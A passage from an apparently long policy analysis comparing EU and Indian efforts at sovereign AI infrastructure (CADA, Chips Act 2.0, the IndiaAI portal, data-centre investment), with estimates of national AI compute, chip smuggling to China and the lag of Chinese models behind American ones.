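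The European Parliament may make the act stricter. Its two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on November 11, 2026. They worry about "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Under the Commission's text, a provider applies to the authorities of the country where it has its main establishment, and the label is valid throughout the EU unless another country objects. A provider could therefore set up in a lenient country to get its label more easily.

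Under the draft report, a common list would replace national decisions about which level each activity needs. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, private operators in critical sectors would also have to assess their own activities, but the higher levels would apply only to a company's critical activities. Parliament hasn't adopted a final position, and it still has to agree on a text with the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

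### The 20% target for chips

The first Chips Act, adopted in 2023, was meant to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). An Austrian official quoted in News.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren* said the goal had been unrealistic from the start and the EU was no longer pursuing it. Yet the European Commission's proposal for a successor law, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), still says the new law should help the EU meet its 2030 target.

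The market has grown too quickly for Europe to reach the target. World chip sales were $796 billion in 2025 and are forecast to reach $1.91 trillion in 2027. A region with 10% of the market in 2025 would need to increase its sales almost fivefold to hold 20% in 2027. Most of the growth comes from AI processors and their memory, which Europe hardly makes. A Commission official told Science|Business that the first act had at least maintained Europe's share while the market doubled. Keeping that share is an achievement, but it doesn't show how much the act contributed.

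The share is also a poor guide to what Europe can make on its own territory, because the Commission counts the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, including toolmakers and design firms. If Intel had built its planned €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, Germany would have gained an advanced chip factory, but the share wouldn't have risen, because Intel is American.

Chips Act 2.0 puts more emphasis on customers. Public buyers could consider security of supply when buying equipment that contains chips, and the EU would organise joint purchases to give new European products a first market. The proposal also includes a factory for AI chips that would combine the smallest circuits with advanced packaging, but pilot production would start between 2030 and 2033. European data centres built under CADA will therefore have to use foreign AI chips for most of the decade.

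Permits for advanced chip factories take an average of 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing locations, according to Computer Weekly, and subsidies can take even longer. Austria has reserved €2.8 billion for chip projects but has awarded only about €550 million, to ams Osram and Infineon. It has extended the programme's end date from 2031 to 2035, partly because the EU's reviews of such large subsidies can take years.

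The Commission says that companies and governments have committed over €52 billion to factories under the first act. It now aims for €120 billion of public and private investment, according to Bits&Chips, but this is a goal rather than a budget. From 2028 the EU's contribution would come from a new European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission has proposed €234 billion for the fund for 2028–2034, and Parliament's industry committee supports €264 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase*.

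The fund would also replace 14 existing programmes and pay for defence research, so chipmakers would have to compete for its money. The EU's Committee of the Regions wants a separate chip budget within the fund (APA-OTS, *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0*, 2026), but its opinion isn't binding. Parliament and the Council hope to agree on the law by the second quarter of 2027.

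The EU has a separate plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models. The Commission opened a call for bids on July 30, 2026, and hopes to raise €20 billion from public and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). By comparison, the four biggest American spenders planned about $650 billion for 2026 alone.

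### What ASML gives Europe

Europe's most valuable position in the AI supply chain comes from ASML's lithography machines and hardly depends on how many chips Europe makes. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need these machines to expand their most advanced production, and Nvidia needs TSMC. A Dutch refusal to export them would eventually limit the supply of AI chips to American companies. Chips Act 2.0 partly reflects this. The Commission wants to increase the EU's "indispensability", and European Parliament Research lists lithography among the strengths the proposal should build on.

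The EU doesn't control ASML's exports, because the Dutch government decides on the licences. The United States has leverage because ASML relies on American parts and technology, and has used it to restrict sales to China. The Netherlands would find it much harder to restrict sales to the United States or its suppliers.

A refusal would also take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep running the machines they already have until they needed parts or servicing. American companies could suspend cloud services or AI models within a day. In an open dispute, Europe would probably be hurt long before American AI developers ran short of chips. ASML would lose most of its revenue, since nearly all its customers are outside Europe. Europe also buys the chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines.

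ASML is therefore most useful to Europe for deterring Washington from starting such a dispute. Even for that, the Dutch government must coordinate with Germany, where Carl Zeiss makes ASML's optics, and accept most of the commercial risk on behalf of countries that have no say in the decision.

### India's subsidised chips

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government approves private suppliers of GPUs and pays part of the price when eligible start-ups, universities and researchers rent them through an online portal. The mission has a budget of more than 100 billion rupees and has supported some 20 models. Business Standard (2026) reports that over 38,000 GPUs are available at about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour, compared with an initial target of 10,000 GPUs.

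In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* found that users were renting only 15,114 of the roughly 40,000 GPUs on the Indian government's portal. The portal had just over 300 users after almost a year, yet the government planned to add another 25,000 GPUs, mainly Nvidia B200s.

Each user received about 50 GPUs on average. Even 50 H100s would take more than five years to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A few model developers have presumably received far more, but most users must be doing smaller jobs, such as adapting existing models.

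Takshashila suspects that bureaucracy keeps people away. Outlook Respawn cites strict eligibility rules, uncertainty about renewals and a seven-day limit on some leases for adapting models. Two suppliers have also been slow to install their equipment, so part of the idle capacity may not be ready for use. By 2026 the government had released only about 4 billion rupees, or roughly 4% of the mission's budget.

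Commercial cloud services are also easy to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Indian start-ups and researchers preferred Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which bundle computing with storage and support and attract new customers with free credits. The portal's low prices therefore have to make up for a lot of inconvenience. Simpler rules would probably bring in more users and would cost much less than 25,000 more GPUs.

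India's AI mission pays the full cost of training a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many uses) and 40% of the cost of inference, according to an opinion article in Rising Kashmir. The article argues that India is undermining its plan for a domestic GPU by 2029, because the mission pays developers to use Nvidia chips and guarantees no purchases of Indian ones. China has given its chipmakers early customers by setting quotas for domestic chips in public data centres. But Chinese companies already had AI chips to sell. India has none yet, so a quota today would leave its developers with no chips to use.

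The India Semiconductor Mission won't enable India to make advanced AI chips soon. The government set it up in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees, about $10 billion at the time, and it can pay up to half the cost of a factory. Its largest project is a plant in Gujarat where Tata Electronics and Powerchip of Taiwan plan to make chips with circuits of 28 nanometres and larger. These are useful for cars and household appliances, but advanced AI chips need much smaller circuits. A GPU designed in India would therefore probably be made in a foreign factory subject to American export rules.

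### The data-centre boom

Private investment is much larger than the government's programmes. Rhodium Group's October 2026 study, *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, reports more than $300 billion in commitments to Indian data centres over the previous year, about 250 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Rhodium expects operating capacity to at least triple in three years, and more optimistic forecasts are for sixfold growth. However, companies often announce more than they build, and a commitment doesn't mean they have secured land or electricity.

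Low costs explain part of the boom. Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai. The national government's 2026 budget also gives foreign companies a 20-year tax holiday, until 2047, on cloud services that they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. States add their own concessions on land, power and duties.

Rhodium's main finding is that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it. Indian companies leave even subsidised GPUs idle, so the new data centres will mainly serve foreign clients. The tax holiday encourages this by rewarding foreign sales. Rhodium treats the idle GPUs as a sign of weak domestic demand, but Takshashila's explanation would fit the same figures, and it is hard to tell how much Indian companies would use if access were easier. Still, $300 billion of data centres is so far beyond current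 Indian use that Rhodium is probably right that most customers will be foreign.

Electricity could slow the boom, even though India is building solar plants rapidly. In the second quarter of 2026, India discarded over 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of the total, because the grid couldn't carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, enough for several of the largest AI data centres. But data centres run day and night, and this power was available only during the day and often in the wrong place. Industrial customers pay high charges that subsidise other users, so their electricity can be expensive even when solar generation is cheap. A typical project also needs 30 to 40 separate approvals.

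The larger political risk is in the states. They have justified their incentives with promises of jobs, but data centres employ few people once construction ends. Rhodium expects pressure to revise the terms as local communities see their land, water and power going to computing for foreigners. The national tax holiday looks safer. The national government could also require companies to keep more data in India, which would raise domestic demand for data centres but annoy the American companies building them.

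Rhodium expected Chinese developers short of chips to rent spare capacity in India as long as American law allowed it. Three weeks later, the BIS rule on remote access blocked most such rentals, so Indian data centres now have a reason to look for American, European or Gulf customers instead.

### A supercomputer from Abu Dhabi

In February 2026, India and the United Arab Emirates signed an agreement that shows how countries can combine their resources. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment comparison of the two countries, describes the plan. G42, a technology group owned by the Emirati state, will install a supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chip company, and an Abu Dhabi university. The money comes from the Emirates, the chips are American, and Indian law will govern the system and require the data to stay in India.

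Joshi takes the deal as evidence that countries can manage dependence even though complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most. The UAE has capital and experience building AI infrastructure, while India has many more potential users and a government that can set conditions for access to them. India gets a large machine without paying for it and keeps legal authority over its data.

The machine is modest by the standards of the leading developers. Its planned speed of 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) equals about 4,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 8,000 if it refers to 16-bit ones. Both are well below the roughly 25,000 GPUs that were idle on the IndiaAI portal in February. The agreement protects India against the misuse of its data much better than against a cut-off in chip supply, because legal authority over the data doesn't extend to the hardware, and Washington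 can refuse to license more chips or replacements.

### What each has to work with

The EU has much more demand to draw on than India. Its economy is about five times the size of India's, and EU law can require public bodies in 27 countries to favour certain kinds of supplier. India has more people, but its many AI users don't yet generate enough paid use to fill its data centres. If Indian companies and public services start to use AI intensively, the capacity will already be there. Europe has customers who are ready to pay but too few data centres nearby.

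India has recently been more successful at attracting capital. The $300 billion committed there in a year is more than the Commission hopes to see invested in chips and gigafactories combined, and India should triple its capacity in about half the time it would take the EU. But investors in India choose which customers to serve, and the tax holiday gives up much of the revenue India might have earned from foreign sales. If the EU can find the funds, it would have more say over the projects it helps to finance.

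The EU and India both have skilled people, though in different fields. Europe is strong in research, open-source software and the kind of engineering behind ASML's machines. Van Lanschot and Solier argue that European cloud companies suffer from small size rather than a lack of innovation. India has a large IT industry that installs and adapts software for companies worldwide, which makes it a useful partner for American AI developers looking for customers. Under Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion, those engineers would be a national advantage. However, much of their work raises the productivity of foreign firms, and India will benefit more when its own firms can afford the same services.

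The EU and India have opposite strengths in legal authority. The EU can write purchasing and product rules for the whole single market but can't issue or refuse an export licence for ASML. India's national government can act on security grounds without consulting other countries, and Rhodium notes that it has been willing to do so against Chinese technology companies. But a data-centre investor in India also depends on state governments, which can change their terms. India has no company like ASML whose products it could withhold. It can exclude a foreign company from its market or take control of a data centre on its soil, but the chips in that data centre would lose value within a few years, and the owner would be unlikely to send new ones.

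### Whether sovereign AI is worth its cost

Van Lanschot argues that Europe's critical systems run on technology that someone else can switch off. Washington's order of June 2026 made that more than theoretical for AI models. Data are also at risk, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American technology companies in some circumstances. According to a University of Cologne legal opinion cited by Digital Magazin, this applies even to data stored in the EU.

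Public contracts could also help European cloud companies reach a competitive size. A cloud company with more customers can spread its costs and learn from more users, so a region that always buys the best foreign service may never develop a competitor. This is a reason to give European companies business even if a cut-off never happens, but reaching a competitive size would require much larger orders than CADA is likely to produce.

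The main argument against CADA is its cost. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports an estimate by the think tank ECIPE that CADA would cost €115 billion over ten years, compared with at most €18 billion in the Commission's assessment. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the total comes from effects on private companies, which would arise mainly if the EU extended the rules to sectors such as banking and energy. Without those effects, ECIPE's estimate is around €35 billion, still about twice the Commission's. ECIPE is right that changing providers can require rewriting software, because an organisation that has built its systems around one company's cloud can't simply copy them to another.

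Whether CADA is worth its cost depends heavily on the risk of a cut-off from American cloud services. The EU produces roughly €19 trillion of goods and services a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden cut-off would cost 5% of one month's output, or about €80 billion, and that CADA would prevent the whole loss. At the Commission's upper estimate of €1.8 billion a year, the act would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off were a little over 2% a year. At ECIPE's €11.5 billion a year, the chance would have to be about 14%. The actual thresholds are higher because CADA would prevent only part of the loss, since it would leave most government data at level 1 and most companies outside the rules.

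Some European politicians and executives accept depending on foreign frontier models for a different reason. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September 2026 that Europe doesn't have to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most value from it. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, wants Europe to put less effort into frontier models and more into using AI in industry. A European frontier laboratory would have to match American spending every year, whereas European factories already have data that American developers lack. This strategy depends on continued access to foreign models, so it works best with a fallback.

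A fallback is much cheaper than full independence. An organisation can use the best foreign service day to day while keeping an open-weight model on computers it controls and a copy of its data in a format other providers can use. The substitute may be worse, but a hospital, for example, needs it only to keep working until service returns. India could set up something similar with the subsidised GPUs that nobody is renting. However, the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Beijing has proposed export licences for the largest ones, so users should download them in advance.

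Partial dependence is therefore cheaper, and safe enough for most public services and companies if they have tested their fallback. It is much less safe for defence, intelligence and the control of power grids, where an interruption of a few hours could be serious and foreign access to data could do permanent harm. CADA draws roughly the right distinction between these cases, but level 2 accepts assurances an American company may not be able to honour, and even level 4 depends on imported chips. A stock of spare processors would partly reduce the risk from relying on imports, but the proposal doesn't require one.

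## Counting who has the computing power

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. Nvidia reports its revenue but not where each chip ends up, cloud companies rarely name the customers who rent from them, and smuggled chips go unreported. Researchers therefore estimate national totals from sales figures, customs records, satellite images and indictments. The 2026 estimates for China range from 2.8 million to roughly 6 million H100-equivalents. They differ partly because they involve guesswork, and partly because researchers counted at different dates and didn't all count the same things.

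### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A total needs a common unit, because one new Nvidia chip can do the work of several old ones. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, based on peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, applies it to the largest case so far. US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. The others were presumably H100s or H200s, which count as one each:

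(40,000 × 2.5) + (40,000 × 1) = 140,000

Epoch AI's own figure is about 141,000, and the small difference is probably rounding.

China received about 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

Measuring chips by peak speed can understate their usefulness. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that fast memory makes the H20 better than the H100 at inference, or running trained models. If so, that count understates China's inference capacity by more than a million H100s.

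Chinese officials count in exaflops instead. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, according to an official at a state research institute quoted in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected almost the same amount for 2026. The official figure equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit speed, or about 1.3 million if 8-bit.

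### Where the chips are

The UN's independent scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15% and everyone else has 10%. The former Indian diplomat Syed Akbaruddin cited these estimates in the Hindustan Times. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note by the bank MUFG, gives the same American and Chinese shares and puts the EU below 5%.

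The matching figures probably share a source. MUFG credits Epoch AI, which published the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025, so the UN panel may well have used the same data. Epoch AI built this dataset from clusters it could identify individually, and it covers only 10–20% of the world's total, as Tech Jacks Solutions points out. If Chinese operators hide more of their clusters than American ones do, the dataset understates China's share.

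Epoch AI has since made a broader estimate from customs records and chip production. It estimates that the United States received about 72% of the AI compute supplied between 2022 and June 2026. The US share of new supply rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newer method covers far more chips and is the better guide to national shares, although customs records can miss smuggled chips. India has 1.6% of the world's compute, according to the Hindi news site ABP Live.

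Europe and India look stronger in a count of data centres. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Oxford researchers who found that the United States, China and the EU together have over half of the world's most powerful data centres. India has at least five with the compute for advanced AI development, Japan has at least four, and more than 150 countries have none. But in such a count, a data centre with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with several hundred thousand.

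### Who owns them, and whose law applies

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. These figures count chips by owner, so a Microsoft chip in Frankfurt or Mumbai counts as American.

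Whether computing power is counted by location or by ownership makes a large difference to India. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion of investment in Indian AI and cloud infrastructure. Each data centre they finish will raise India's share by location but not its share by ownership. India's 1.6% share is already at least 320,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. The government's subsidised portal offers about 38,000 GPUs.

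The EU's share shrinks in a similar way. American companies have more than 65% of the European cloud market. If they own a similar proportion of the AI chips in Europe, European companies own less than 2% of the world's AI compute. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with the ITU's finding that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

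Several countries' laws can apply to the same chip. EU law governs what Microsoft does with personal data in Frankfurt, but American law can still apply to both the data and the supply of replacement chips. Legal authority is also harder to enforce in some places than in others. BIS may still have jurisdiction over an Nvidia chip in Shanghai, but it can't send officials there to shut the chip down.

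| | Share by location | Share by ownership | What its law reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72–75% | At least 71% | Chips at home, American companies abroad and exports of American-designed chips |
| China | Under 10% to 15% | Just over 5% | Chips on its territory and those waiting for import approval |
| European Union | Under 5% | Probably under 2% | Data centres on its territory, whoever owns them |
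| India | 1.6% | Probably less than 1.6% | Data centres on its territory, whoever owns them |

The EU and India are therefore strongest on the legal question, though their authority doesn't guarantee them newer chips. China has the firmest control over the chips it has, because Chinese companies own most of those on its territory and its officials can inspect them.

### How many chips smugglers brought to China

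Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more compute than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

The estimate combines two models. One estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other estimates how many are resold on the black market inside China. Almost every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the models should produce similar totals. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval.

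The diversion model starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case is a student with six chips, but the cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of the total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were apparently B200s, which are more powerful than H100s.

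Epoch AI then adjusts the list for the chance that some allegations are false and that some chips never reached China. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers arrived there, and suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted to China. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that nothing was diverted in that case.

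Epoch AI then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. It uses a median of 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. A detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 160,000, 25% would imply 520,000, and 10% would imply 1.3 million. Epoch AI's actual results are similar, with a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

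The estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that authorities detect, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

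**Resale.** This model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Some sold dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. Both ranges come from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

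The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that around 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of dealers to 20–200. It also allows for much larger sellers during the American ban on the H20, when one dealer reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips. The model's median for the two years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

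Epoch AI combines the two models by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and averaging the pair. It gives the diversion model more weight because diversion has better documented cases. An extreme result from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary one from the other, so the averages vary less than either model's results do alone. The combined median is still close to the higher of the two models' medians, because each model has a long tail of very large totals that pulls the averages up.

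The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are independent. But some cases appear in both models, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may have been the ones Supermicro's employees diverted. Averaging a good model with a wrong one also doesn't make the result more certain. The real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade records also make a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the Supermicro chips, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit,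 so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

### How much compute China can use

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November 2026 BIS rule restricts. ChinaTalk included them in two estimates that its writers made separately in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
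| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Huawei produced over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute, measured in H100-equivalents, is 47% higher than Zakaria's because it counts 23% more chips and assumes that more of them were B200s and B300s.

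Rented compute is the hardest to count. Zakaria started with known projects, above all a large cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding over 60% to China's own. Zakaria's figures imply an addition of 57%.

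Nick Corvino's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from what Chinese AI systems do and works out how many chips they need:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference keep an estimated 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Businesses account for about 50,000 of these, while 300 million casual users account for only about 1,000.
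2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000.
3. Training uses about 298 million H100-hours a year. A training chip works for about 2,336 hours a year (four months at 80% use), so training needs about 128,000 chips.
4. Together these make about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's whole stock is working at any moment, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

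The two articles arrive at the same total, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Corvino's last step divides by 20%, but Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also appears to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run, and the 20% allows for idle time again. On average, only about 271,000 H100-equivalents would be running at once (237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training), and dividing that by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million. On Corvino's assumptions, the right total is probably between 1.4 million and 2.8 million, depending on what the 20% measures.

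In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, estimated China's total at 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which cited the South China Morning Post. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% coming from American-designed chips. Rented compute makes up 1 million of the current total, or 22%, and would grow to 2.8 million, or 32%, in 2027. The institute published this forecast before BIS restricted rentals.

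The counts of 2.8 million and 4.6 million may differ mostly because they cover different dates. ChinaTalk's count relied largely on data up to the end of 2025, and Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. China's total could have grown by two-thirds in ten months and still have grown more slowly than the world's.

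After BIS issued its rule, ChinaTalk used a new model to estimate that rentals make up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in April. But its estimate of the rented amount, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, was slightly higher than in April and close to the Institute for Progress figure. The share fell because the estimated total was much larger. The new figures imply a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents.

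The April figure for rentals was probably too high for its date. ChinaTalk also reports that sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves 500,000 at the start of the year, half of Zakaria's estimate. Either Zakaria overestimated the undiscovered rentals or the new model omits some of them.

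ChinaTalk now estimates that rentals provide about a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips are newer and come in larger clusters. During training, the chips have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the developer can be far away, so long-distance delays were a weak reason for Zakaria to doubt that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large-scale training at all. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has since found signs that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

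The size of the American lead also depends on what one counts. It is fivefold in the UN panel's figures for supercomputers, more than sevenfold in chips delivered since 2022, and about 16-fold in compute for training, according to the Institute for Progress. The Hudson Institute cites another Institute for Progress estimate, that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. "American" production must mean American designs, since Taiwan makes most of the chips. The comparison shows how weak China's chip manufacturing is, but it leaves out the chips China imports, smuggles or rents, so it understates the computing power its developers can use.

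### What the totals miss

Peak speed is a theoretical maximum, and a chip often spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI therefore created an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, which also accounts for memory and connections. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. One Nvidia GB300 can serve as many of these requests as eight H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak speed.

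Blackwell chips provide half of the world's peak speed but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. American companies have most of these chips, so the American lead in running agents is probably larger than a count in H100-equivalents implies. The index is an estimate and ignores software quality. In a test by Epoch AI, a GB300 running the Chinese model Kimi K3 produced only about half of the predicted output.

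Software is a particular problem for China. ChinaTalk notes that nobody outside Huawei has established how close its chips come to their advertised speed in practice. Nvidia won't repair smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Satellite images show buildings and power equipment rather than processors, so they can't settle these questions, but they do help with estimating scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI sites in China, and estimates that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site.

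A national total also doesn't show how the chips are divided among companies and uses. OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China. Chinese laboratories have to divide their country's chips among themselves, and some of the chips go to video recommendations, online shops and police cameras instead.

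Even a perfect count of usable chips wouldn't predict which country has the best models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, though compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. A developer with better algorithms can match a rival that has more chips, and the Institute for Progress puts Chinese models only about six and a half months behind despite the 16-fold difference in training compute. Algorithms can spread through papers and models through downloads, but serving each additional user takes time on a chip. Compute totals are therefore a better guide to how many people and companies a country's AI industry can serve than to how good its best model is.

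## Comparing models and ranking countries

Researchers compare Chinese and American models by giving them the same tests and working out how long ago an American model did as well as the Chinese one. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind. Countries are harder to rank because a ranking has to combine different measures, such as research papers and data centres, and the order of the United States and China changes with the weight given to each.

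### How to measure a lag in months

No single test covers everything a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines dozens of tests by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each test is. A model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Every model has a single C, so researchers can compare two models that took different tests.

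In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen3 reasoning model that Alibaba released on July 25, 2025 scored 145.3. Among American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed 144 on March 25, and OpenAI's o3 had passed 146 on April 16. The lag is four months counting from Gemini and a little over three counting from o3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to avoid choosing a starting model by fitting a smooth line to each side's scores and measuring the distance between the lines.

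The lag also depends on when it is measured. It falls when a Chinese developer releases a better model, then grows daily until the next one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, no better than Qwen3 had in July, and by then o3 was almost seven months old. Since 2023 the lag has ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven. The average is more informative than a measurement just after a big release.

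The same gap in ability can also be a short or long lag, depending on how fast the frontier is advancing. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found open-weight models 8 points behind closed ones. A four-month lag implies the frontier was rising by about 2 points a month. At half that speed, the same gap would be an eight-month lag.

In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Yet the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used the same company's scores to estimate in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind. An 18-point gap and a three-month lag can both be right if American models improved very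 quickly that autumn.

### Why the estimates differ

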